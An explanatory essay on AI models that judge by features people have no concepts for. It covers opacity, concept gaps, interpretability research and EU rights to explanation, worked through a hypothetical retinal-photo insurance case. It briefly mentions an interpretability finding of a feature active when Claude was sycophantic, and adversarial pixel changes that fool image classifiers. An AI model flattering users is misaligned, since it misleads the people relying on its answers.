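# AI judgments that rely on concepts humans do not possess

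## How trained models come to judge by unnamed patterns

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from examples can come to judge cases by patterns that no person had noticed, named or explained. Trained models can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, although eye doctors knew of no way to do it. Chess programs win with moves that contradict expert teaching, and credit models combine thousands of signals, each too weak to mean much alone. In all these cases, the judgment may be right, but the people who use it may be unable to explain what it is based on.

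### Written rules and fitted models

An insurer that wants to price heart risk can write a rule: add ten percent to the premium if the applicant smokes, and another ten percent if the upper blood pressure reading exceeds 140. The rule uses only words its author already had, and an applicant wrongly charged as a smoker knows what to dispute. Much of AI once worked in a similar way. In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) contrast this "logic-inspired" tradition, in which hand-designed rules operate on hand-designed symbols, with one in which the system learns its own internal representations from data.

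A developer who takes the learning route picks a very general formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and writes no rule about smoking or blood pressure. The developer also gathers examples whose right answers, called labels, are already known. A training procedure runs the formula on an example and measures how far the output is from the label. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After enough rounds, if all goes well, the formula also gives good answers on new examples.

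The formula is usually a neural network. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, writes the simplest kind as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input. Each function is a layer that turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer gives the output, and the earlier ones are hidden layers. The list of numbers a hidden layer produces for an input is a latent representation of that input. A feature is any property of the input that the model's output depends on, whether or not people can see it or name it. *Supervised Machine Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, describes the individual numbers in the hidden layers as features that are "never directly observed" but useful for prediction.

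### A network small enough to read

Suppose a network ranks patients by their risk of a heart attack, using only two numbers from each patient's retinal photograph. The first, x₁, is the brightness of a patch near the centre, and the second, x₂, is the brightness of a patch near the edge. After training, the hidden layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output layer adds them. The table gives invented values for six patients, of whom A, B and C later had a heart attack.

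| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | Latent representation (h₁, h₂) | Score | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | (8, 0) | 8 | yes |
| B | 2 | 7 | (0, 5) | 5 | yes |
| C | 6 | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | yes |
| D | 8 | 2 | (6, 0) | 6 | no |
| E | 5 | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | no |
| F | 3 | 5 | (0, 2) | 2 | no |

One way to measure the quality of the ranking is to compare each patient who had a heart attack with each patient who did not, which gives nine pairs. Patient A outranks D, E and F; B and C each outrank E and F but fall below D. The network orders seven of the nine pairs correctly, or 0.78. This figure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers report the AUROC constantly, but it measures only the ranking. An insurer still has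 to pick a cut-off, and a cut-off of 4 would catch A and B, miss C, and charge D for a heart attack D did not have. The AUROC also does not show which features produced the ranking.

The score here is the contrast between two patches, a feature that has a name and that anyone with a light meter could check. A real network passes the hundreds of thousands of brightness values in a photograph through many layers. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton believe that deep networks do well because features in one layer combine in many different ways into more abstract features in the next. A number deep in the network then measures a combination built up over many layers, and there may be no phrase for it in any language.

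### What training leaves open

Some of a model's intermediate steps match familiar categories, but nothing in ordinary training requires them to. Training adjusts the weights w to make the total error, Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ), as small as possible, where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label and L a measure of how far the output misses the label. This sum compares only outputs with labels and has no term for the steps in between.

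The toy network shows how much freedom this leaves. A second network could have three hidden numbers, h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and compute its score as 2h₃ − h₁ + h₂. For patient B, its hidden numbers are 2, 7 and 0, while the first network's are 0 and 5, but both networks give a score of 5. They also agree on every other photograph, so their errors are always identical and no number of labelled examples could favour one over the other. A person might find the first network's hidden numbers easier to describe, but the training error does not measure that.

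The labels also carry very little human guidance. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton point out that a label picking one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits of information. A yes or no therefore conveys at most one bit, whereas a doctor teaching a student to read the same photograph would point to a vessel, describe its width and explain why it matters. People who label pictures as cats or dogs at least apply their own categories to what they see, but a label such as "had a heart attack within five years" comes from a medical record, and nobody needed to see anything in the photograph to assign it. The model can use whatever in the image correlates with the record.

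Data do contain patterns that nobody was looking for. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) describes a case from intensive care for premature babies. Monitors record the babies' heart rhythm, blood oxygen and much else, and hospitals used to discard nearly all of this data. Researchers who analysed it under medical supervision found signs of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms appeared. Staff knew what every sensor measured, and only the pattern across the measurements was new, whereas an image network may rely on measurements that themselves have no names.

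Researchers disagree about how much of a network is really beyond description. Its latent representations have some order that people can recognise. In an example from *Deep Learning for AI*, a network that represents Tuesday and Thursday by similar lists of numbers will treat them similarly in later layers. The interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that revisits InceptionV1, an early image network that had convinced many in the field that networks pack unrelated things together. One well-known neuron (a single number in a hidden layer) responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change to the model's size or training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer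 easily interpretable.

That result is evidence against the claim that trained networks are inherently uninterpretable, but it applies less well to networks that analyze retinal images. InceptionV1 learned to sort everyday photographs into categories that people had supplied, so an observer who looks at what activates a neuron already has words for it. An observer studying a network trained on medical records has no such vocabulary. Even when individual neurons can be interpreted, this does not fully explain how thousands of them combine in one decision.

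Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have turned away from seeking a complete account of how networks work. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind moved from "ambitious" reverse-engineering of networks to problems it can try to solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives the urgency of present safety problems as a reason, so these changes in priorities are weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, though decent evidence that nobody should expect it soon.

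### Ana's premium

In a hypothetical case, Ana renews her life insurance, and the insurer asks for a retinal photograph. The insurer has trained a model on past customers' photographs and their later claims. The model gives Ana's photograph a high risk score, so the insurer raises her premium. An eye doctor looks at the same photograph and finds nothing unusual. Ana asks the insurer why she has to pay more.

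The insurance industry is close to this. Hannover Re's *Inspiring solutions* describes a pilot in South Africa in which the reinsurer explored AI "video selfies" for life and health insurance applications. The software analyses the face's geometry and blood flow to estimate body mass index, blood pressure and heart rate variability. Unlike Ana's score, these estimates have names, and an applicant could have a nurse check the blood pressure.

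People would call her insurer's model opaque, but the word covers several situations. Müller quotes a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters for knowledge. So when someone calls a process opaque, we can ask to whom it is opaque, and why. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, and Ana could encounter each of them.

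The insurer may refuse to tell Ana how its model works. It may call the model a trade secret, or fear that customers who understood it would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn against accepting such claims without question, since secrecy can also hide error and bias. They also note that a decision system is hard to reconstruct from outside, because its results are spread across many people and often only the firm can evaluate them together. Ana, for example, sees only her own premium.

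If the insurer handed over the code, Ana might not have the training to read it. Burrell called this technical illiteracy, and an engineer working for Ana could make up for it.

An engineer might read every line of a model's code, list every weight, and reproduce the score it gave a photograph to the last decimal, yet still be unable to say what about the photograph raised the score. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on medical AI, calls this "cognitive mismatch", meaning that the system's reasoning does not fit into terms humans can understand. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) notes that a modern network's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, and that it is extremely hard to convey this state to a layperson in a usable form.

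These situations call for different responses, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes from Burrell and applies to AI governance. A court order can end secrecy and an expert can supply technical knowledge, but with cognitive mismatch there may be nothing further to disclose and no expert to ask. Müller distinguishes three degrees of opacity. It is "shallow" when the institution could find the reasons but the person judged does not have them, "standard" when the experts do not know what the system does either, and "deep" when even the experts' best efforts could not remove the opacity. Ana can't tell from the insurer's letter which of these she faces, and an insurer with something to hide has a motive to present a shallow case as a deep one.

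For that reason, Cofone and Strandburg are also sceptical about technical opacity. They argue that the firm chose its model, and that a more explainable one often performs only slightly worse. Even where nobody can follow the computation, the firm can disclose what it trained the model to predict, what data it used, and how often the model errs for different groups. These disclosures would help a regulator and might well expose a bad model, but Ana would not learn from them what in her photograph cost her money.

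### Why people ask for reasons

According to Wachter and colleagues, people in Ana's position want reasons so that they can understand why the decision came out as it did, have grounds to contest it, and learn what they could change to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, emphasize contesting. They hold that opaque automated decisions impede people's agency and that the right kind of knowledge can restore some of it. Müller adds that someone who asks why an application was rejected wants not only a causal account but also a justification, meaning reasons that would make the decision fair. A full printout of the network's weights would be a causal account of a sort, but Ana couldn't use it for any of these purposes. In some settings, the law also requires firms to explain their decisions.

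An explanation for Ana would have to be one she can follow and use, and would have to report what the score really depended on. A short, familiar reason ("your blood vessels look older than you are") might satisfy her and be false. If the score depended on features for which Ana, her doctor and the insurer have no concepts, it is unclear whether any explanation can meet both demands, and what the insurer owes her if none can.

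## What it means to lack a concept

A concept is a way of sorting cases that someone can apply to new cases and use in reasoning. Suppose the insurer's engineers trace Ana's high score to a single feature of her photograph. Ana, her doctor or the engineers have a concept for that feature only if they can sort new photographs by it and use it in reasoning.

### Recognising, naming, inferring and reusing

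Someone who has the concept "smoker" can usually recognise smokers and knows a word for them. They can also draw inferences (a smoker probably carries a lighter and has a higher risk of lung disease) and use the concept in tasks unlike the ones they learned it in, such as seating guests at a wedding.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Most people can recognise a friend's walk from across the street without being able to describe it. Others can use a word but know little about what it stands for. In *Making AI Intelligible*, a philosophical book about what AI outputs mean, Cappelen and Dever (2021) recall Tyler Burge's example of arthritis. Medical experts settle that the word stands for a disease of the joints, and patients who use it refer to that disease even if they have odd beliefs about it. Cappelen and Dever think people might borrow meanings from an artificial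 expert in the same way.

If they are right, Ana would need to know very little to refer correctly to the insurer's feature. The insurer could name it "retinal factor S" and tell her that she has a lot of it, and she could then use the name in a letter of complaint. But she couldn't find S in another photograph or work out what follows from having it. S would not be a nameable concept, meaning one that people already have a word or short description for and can apply with fair agreement.

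Tests of concept possession have to account for these differences. A doctor who learned by practice to pick out photographs with a lot of S would show that they could recognize it. Testing whether the doctor could reason with S would require other questions, such as whether S should rise with age.

### Five kinds of gap

A concept gap is the difference between what a model's judgment depends on and what the people concerned can recognise, name or understand. It can arise in at least five ways.

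Sometimes people cannot perceive the feature that an AI's judgment depends on. Researchers can make an image classifier fail badly by altering a photograph's pixels too slightly for the human eye to detect. Cappelen and Dever discuss this kind of case for a program that detects stop signs. The program's output depends on the alteration, but people cannot see it however long they stare at the photograph.

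In other cases, people can see all the relevant information but have not noticed the pattern in it. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo astonished experts with move 37. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the program may have picked up a general pattern in the position that no human had thought of. This is a conjecture, since nobody had identified such a pattern, and a program can also find a surprising move by searching further ahead than people can.

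People may also notice something and have no word for it. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness, often in company. English speakers know the feeling but need a phrase to describe it. A new word can fill this gap, as "doomscroll" did for a habit many people already had.

A model may use only familiar concepts but weight them in a way people would not expect. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes an old American credit-scoring system that gave applicants points for time at their current address. Less than six months earned 39 points, between six months and about a year and a half earned 30, and the next two years earned 27. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed seven and a half years. Everyone understands "length of residence", but few would guess that someone who moved in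 last month scored better than someone who had stayed for five years.

Finally, there may be too many small features to hold in mind. Cappelen and Dever imagine a credit-scoring network called SmartCredit, which receives about 100,000 numbers about an applicant named Lucie, including her number of Twitter followers and how often she has "liked" commercial posts on Facebook. Lucie could understand either number alone. But the effect of one number can depend on the value of another, and even 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs.

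There might be a sixth kind of gap, involving concepts that humans could never acquire. Cappelen and Dever think that almost certainly no human mind could really grasp the property of images that their stop sign detector responds to, because it is enormously complicated. But that may only make it an extreme case of too many small features.

The table gives invented examples of what the engineers might find behind Ana's score, and what might then help her.

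| Gap | What Ana's score might depend on | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | Differences in shade too slight for the eye | Software that exaggerates the differences |
| Visible but unnoticed | The angle at which certain vessels branch, which no doctor had thought to measure | Marking the angle on several photographs |
| Noticed but unnamed | A look that experienced eye doctors recognise and cannot describe | A new word, taught with examples |
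| Familiar but oddly weighted | Vessel width, which raises the score up to a point and then lowers it | A statement of the rule and evidence for why it holds |
| Too many small features | Thousands of faint differences, each adding almost nothing | A summary, which would leave most of them out |

A real model could have several of these gaps at once, and its accuracy would not show which. When a model can tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph and eye doctors can't, the doctors may be overlooking something visible, or there may be nothing an unaided eye could see. The gap also depends on the person. An eye doctor may have a concept that Ana lacks, in which case the doctor can explain it to her.

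### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

People who complain that they can't understand a model may mean either of two things, which Selbst and Barocas argue law and computer science have often confused. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically inspect or comprehend them. It is *nonintuitive* when people can see which relationship it relies on but can't sensibly explain why that relationship exists. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example of a nonintuitive rule from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats at breakfast.

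For Selbst and Barocas, the minimum for understanding a model is being able to simulate it, which means working out in one's head what output a given input would produce. They list four mathematical properties that affect how hard this is:

- In a *linear* model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, as in y = a + bx.
- In a *monotonic* one, raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction.
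- In a *continuous* one, the output never jumps.
- *Dimensionality* is the number of variables, and people cannot picture more than three dimensions.

The residence rule is not linear, monotonic or continuous. Its points fall in steps from 39 to 30 to 27 and later rise again. Anyone with the list of points could still apply it, so the rule on its own is nonintuitive but not inscrutable. SmartCredit is inscrutable, so nobody can even ask whether its rules make sense.

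A clear description of a model's rules would resolve inscrutability, but a nonintuitive model needs an explanation of why its rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas doubt that restricting models to causes rather than correlations would provide one. The real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange, since a person's decision may depend on mood, sleep, food and much else. Requiring every rule to match intuition would also lose much of the benefit of machine learning, which can find true patterns that nobody would have guessed.

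Selbst and Barocas mention features that have no equivalent in human thought only in a footnote. They count them as a further source of inscrutability but set them aside, because the models that lenders use mostly take features that experts have crafted by hand, such as length of employment. That was reasonable for credit in 2018, but it does not apply to Ana's case, where the features came from training rather than from experts. Before the insurer could describe its rules to her, it would need some way to say what the rules are about.

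### Machine space, human space and new words

In 2022 the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim drew the problem as two overlapping circles. One circle, M, contains the concepts machines have, and the other, H, contains the concepts humans have. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains the concepts they share, H − M those only humans have, and M − H those only machines have.

Kim also co-wrote the 2025 paper on vocabulary with Hewitt and colleagues, who reproduce the drawing and warn that even the overlap may be misleading. For example, in 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single number inside a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label it sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has worked out yet.

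The drawing is useful, but it leaves out a good deal. A grandmaster, an eye doctor and Ana have different concepts, so one circle can't represent all humans. Each concept is either inside a circle or outside it, which leaves no place for someone who knows the word but can't recognise an instance. And the rule that uses "length of residence" baffles people even though that concept is in the overlap. M − H therefore covers only part of what people fail to understand about models.

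Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should invent new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines lack. A good word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys very little. Words also combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so people can use one new word in many sentences. The researchers have begun training such words into language models. They accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and that people can only learn concepts close enough to what they already know. The grandmasters who learned chess ideas drawn from the program AlphaZero were among the strongest players in the world, so their success is little evidence of what an amateur could learn.

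Some people expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close without new words. The overlap seems to have grown as models progressed from barely writing a paragraph to writing poetry and code, and larger models might close the rest of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues answer that models will probably keep reacting to meaningless changes in their input in ways people can't follow. They add that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap, since people by definition don't know how to do what those machines do. But superhuman ability doesn't always require new concepts. A pocket calculator beats everyone at multiplication using ideas that children learn in primary school. A superhuman system may have new concepts, or it may apply old ones faster and more accurately, and researchers have to find out which in each case.

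Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always describe something new at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues allow that a description may be possible for any concept, but say it could be long and cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time you mention one. If a description is always possible, the argument for new words is mostly about convenience, and it is strongest for people who discuss the same concept repeatedly, such as researchers and doctors. Ana needs to understand only one decision and could put up with three paragraphs. She would have a more serious problem if no description were much shorter than the network itself.

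Others would prefer a complete map of a network's low-level parts and what each one does. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this approach can scale to ever larger models. They note that biologists have mapped all the nerve connections of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not meaningfully understand the system. Engineers have somewhat more to work with, because they can read and change every weight in a network, while a wiring diagram shows only what connects to what. But reading every weight does not by itself explain Ana's score.

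### Whether machines have concepts at all

Drawing a circle M for machine concepts assumes that machines have concepts. On a deflationary view, a trained network contains only numbers that correlate usefully with things in the world, and calling them "concepts" is imprecise.

Cappelen and Dever give this view to Alfred, an imaginary AI developer, who says that the credit score of 550 SmartCredit gives Lucie doesn't mean anything. According to Alfred, the bank takes the score into account because it comes from a reliable tool, and a tool such as a hammer doesn't need to mean anything to be useful. Cappelen and Dever reply that people use a hammer to get something done but consult a credit score to learn something, so they need to know what the score is about. On their own theory, a kind of *externalism*, this depends partly on the system's history and surroundings, so it can't be discovered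 by examining the system alone, just as examining a banknote's threads can't show what makes it valuable. SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because its makers trained it against cases that people had labelled as high or low risk.

Alfred could answer that the score is evidence of risk, much as smoke is evidence of fire, without being *about* risk. Cappelen and Dever think this is harder to defend than it looks. Their stop sign detector responds to some structural property of images that went along with stop signs in training, but tiny alterations to an image can produce one without the other. Alfred therefore has to show that the detector is reliable evidence of stop signs. The alterations don't settle whether the detector is about stop signs, because an externalist can say that it is and that it sometimes gets them wrong, while Alfred can say that it only ever responded to the structural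 property. Cappelen and Dever admit that they have not refuted Alfred.

Their theory also would not help Ana much. It explains how a score can mean "high risk", which she already knows, and they concede that this falls far short of justifying the score.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) focuses more on what happens inside a network. Many philosophical theories of what an internal state represents appeal to the *information* it carries, its *use*, or both. A state carries information about cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions. Its use is its effect on later processing and output, for example if boosting it makes the system produce text about cats.

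An experiment with the board game Othello tested both whether a network contained information about the board and whether it used that information. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's latent representation as its input, to detect whether there was a black tile on a given square. The probe succeeded, so the information was there, but the network might not have used it. The researchers therefore altered the latent representation so that it corresponded to a white tile, and the network made moves that suited a white tile better. This is strong evidence that, at least for the Othello board, the representation affects the network's moves and doesn't merely correlate with the tiles.

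Finding a feature is weaker evidence that the network has concepts, because, as Chalmers points out, a feature need not be a concept. In research on Anthropic's model Claude, one feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a person can flatter others without having any concept of flattery. Other experiments found only partial abilities. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. That looks like inference, but when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the model did not produce the Eiffel Tower, though a person who held the belief probably would have.

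Finding a concept in a network also does not show how the network uses it. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system representing "kill humans" and in one representing "don't kill humans". If engineers found that a feature for smoking was active while the insurer's model processed Ana's photograph, they still would not know whether the model had classed her as a smoker or a non-smoker.

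Some people deny that AI systems have beliefs or goals because the systems have no minds. Chalmers offers them broader versions of these notions that do not require a mind. In this broader sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This avoids the argument about minds, but a standard that a thermostat meets can't show that a network has concepts it could reuse in new tasks. A large language model may well have some. The insurer's network uses its features only to produce a single risk score, so "concept" may be too strong a word for them.

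Ana has a problem whether or not the network has a concept of the feature, because her premium depends on it. Whether the network has the concept matters more for what anyone could teach her. A person might be able to learn the network's way of sorting photographs and reason with it, if it is useful beyond this one score. But if the network has only picked up thousands of correlations that happen to predict insurance claims, there may be little to learn apart from the score.

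## What an explanation for a layperson has to do

Ana has asked why her premium went up, and the insurer has to reply. Even if its engineers know exactly which feature of her photograph raised the score, they still have to explain it in a letter she can use, which is hard when the feature has no name.

### Intelligible, faithful and sufficient

An explanation is *intelligible* if its intended hearer can follow and use it. It is *faithful* if it reports the factors the judgment really depended on, and *sufficient* if it covers enough of them to account for the outcome.

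There are rough tests for each. To see whether Ana has understood an explanation, the insurer could show her another customer's photograph and ask what the explanation implies about it. Engineers can check faithfulness by altering the feature the explanation mentions and seeing whether the score changes. To check sufficiency, they can set every feature the explanation mentions to an ordinary value and see whether the decision changes.

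John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, finds similar aims in research on explainable AI, but one of them is to explain exhaustively how the system works. Ana needs less than that. If one feature pushed her score past the cutoff, the letter can leave out thousands of others that barely mattered.

Say the insurer charges more to anyone who scores above 60. A typical customer scores 40, and Ana scores 74. The engineers find that her blood vessels are slightly wider than usual, which added 4 points. The other 30 came from "retinal factor S", which nobody can recognise or describe. (This assumes that the contributions simply add up. In a real network they often depend on one another, which makes the letter harder still to write.) The insurer has several options:

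| What the letter could contain | Intelligible? | Faithful? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your vessels are slightly wide" | Yes | Yes | No. With ordinary vessels she would score 70 and pay the same |
| "Your vessels have aged early" | Yes | No. The model does not measure this | It would be, if it were true |
| The full calculation of S | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You have a lot of S" | She can repeat it but not use it | Yes | Yes. With an ordinary amount of S she would score 44 |

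If the 30 points had come from smoking, one sentence would have met all three conditions. Because they came from S, each letter fails at least one condition. The second letter is the most dangerous because Ana cannot tell it from a true explanation. She might spend money on treatment for her vessels and find at the next renewal that her score has not changed.

The conflict may not be permanent. If it turned out that Ana could learn to see S, the fourth letter would become a good one.

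### A phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on how much a company must explain to meet this requirement.

A mobile phone operator refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as too low. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency gave her no further information, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and CK went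 to court again.

The Vienna court that heard CK's case noticed that the information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused a 10-euro contract. The agency's explanation was easy enough to follow, but it seems to have described a different calculation.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the agency disclose much more, including the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The agency would also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

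The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it gave in her case. A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The court reasoned that people have a right to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and that they can't do either properly unless they understand the reasons for it.

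The judges also ruled that complex calculations don't excuse a company from the duty to explain. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

They did suggest one fairly simple way to comply. The national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

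### Whether the insurer could comply

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, and the judgment also explicitly requires an intelligible one. It is less specific about how much the explanation must cover. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case in 2024, had proposed a stricter standard. He wrote that the information must be complete enough for the person to verify a causal link between the criteria and the result, and that it should include the criteria and their weighting. The judgment does not repeat this test. It requires that people can understand which of their personal data the company used, and the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used".

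For CK, these standards are nearly equivalent. The expert's examples of her data included date of birth, address and sex, each of which is also a named feature. If the agency tells her which data it used and how other data would have changed the score, she learns what the score depended on.

Ana supplied a photograph. She would learn almost nothing from being told "We used your retinal photograph" or "A different photograph would have scored lower," even though the first is true. The judgment is written in terms of personal data, but Ana needs to know about a feature inside a single piece of data.

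On a lenient reading, the insurer could still comply. It could write that a network trained on past customers' photographs and claims gives each photograph a score, that anyone above 60 pays more, and that Ana scored 74. This describes a procedure the insurer actually used, and a layperson can follow it.

On a stricter reading, the lenient letter would fail, because the judges said that people must be able to understand the reasons that led to the decision, and the letter leaves out the reason for Ana's 74. Since complexity is no excuse, the insurer would have to explain S intelligibly or stop setting premiums this way. That is an inference, because the judgment doesn't discuss features without names or declare any kind of model unlawful. But the strict reading better fits the purpose of the right, since the lenient letter would let Ana contest very little beyond whether the photograph was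 hers.

Richard de la Tour also suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help people understand a decision. Examples might suit Ana's case better than words. The insurer could show her some photographs that scored high because of S and some that scored low. Retinas are distinctive enough to identify people, so anonymising the photographs would take care. Ana might also see no difference between the two groups.

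### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a separate right to explanation, which the European consumer organisation BEUC describes in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). The right applies when a company bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes pricing life and health insurance, so it covers systems like the one that scored Ana.

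Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and BEUC concludes that the GDPR takes precedence when it applies. The GDPR's rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so the new right matters most when a person makes the final decision. For example, Article 86 can cover an underwriter's decision to set Ana's premium after reading her score.

BEUC argues that the Court of Justice's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to the AI Act. The insurer would then have the same difficulty with S under the Act. Otherwise, the "main elements" of the decision might just be Ana's age, smoking record and retinal score, which the insurer could list without knowing what S is.

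It is unclear whether Ana can rely on Article 86 yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A company could argue that until those rules apply, no system on the list legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can use the right.

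The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. An insurer that introduces its model early and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore not have to give Ana an explanation under Article 86 for years, though it would still have its duties under the GDPR.

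### Knowing the rules and acting on them

The law requires explanations mainly so that people can contest decisions. Philosophers have proposed other purposes, and an unnamed feature interferes with some of them more than others.

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to the institutions that make important decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within the rules. Knowing the rules in advance helps them plan, and knowing afterwards how the institution applied the rules helps them find mistakes and hold someone responsible.

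The concept gap prevents much of this. Ana can't tell how much S she has, and the insurer can't tell her what would lower it, so she can't plan around a rule about S. She would also have trouble spotting a mistake, because she wouldn't know whether a high value for S came from her retina or from a smudge on the lens.

Ana can still advocate for herself in some ways that require knowing about the insurer's practices but not about S. She can ask for a new photograph and see whether the score changes. She can find out what the insurer trained the model to predict, and argue publicly that insurers shouldn't price people by their retinas. She can also look for an insurer that doesn't ask for a photograph.

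### Giving reasons without the mechanism

Zerilli thinks critics of explainable AI expect too much. When a judge explains a lenient sentence by saying the offender seemed remorseful, nobody asks for a description of the judge's brain. People explain each other's actions through beliefs and desires, and such explanations are often enough to show whether a decision was justified. Zerilli classifies humans with image-recognition networks, as systems whose workings nobody can follow even part by part.

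The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without studying its circuits. For Zerilli, an explanation of an automated decision often needs only to have this belief-and-desire structure, or something close to it, and to track what the system does. It can leave out the mechanism, and sometimes even depart from how the system computes its answer.

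This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a full account of the network's weights, but Ana still lacks the reason for her score. An explanation in Zerilli's style might be that the model "believes" she is at high risk and "wants" premiums to match risk. That fits the model's behaviour very well, but she already knew it. A more useful explanation would have to give the content of the belief that led to the high score, and that content is S.

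The insurer could use a familiar concept as a stand-in and tell Ana that the model treats her as someone whose vessels have aged early. If apparent vessel age predicted the model's scores for nearly everyone, Zerilli's approach might allow this explanation, and it would give a regulator a fair idea of how the model behaves. But in the worked example, vessel age had nothing to do with Ana's score, so the explanation would be false for her even if it described the model well in general. The concept gap doesn't refute Zerilli's view that explanations may omit the mechanism, but it does mean that a reasons-based explanation may be either uninformative or wrong about the person who asked.

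### Which decisions need an explanation

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins objects to the common demand that AI systems be explainable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. People don't have to explain every choice they make, but they do have to explain sending someone to prison. Similarly, some uses of an opaque model are harmless and others are not.

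On this view, S could be acceptable in another setting. If a clinic used the same network to decide which patients to invite for a heart scan, the scan would show whether the network was right, and few patients would feel wronged by an unexplained invitation. But no later test would correct a higher premium, and the premium costs Ana money.

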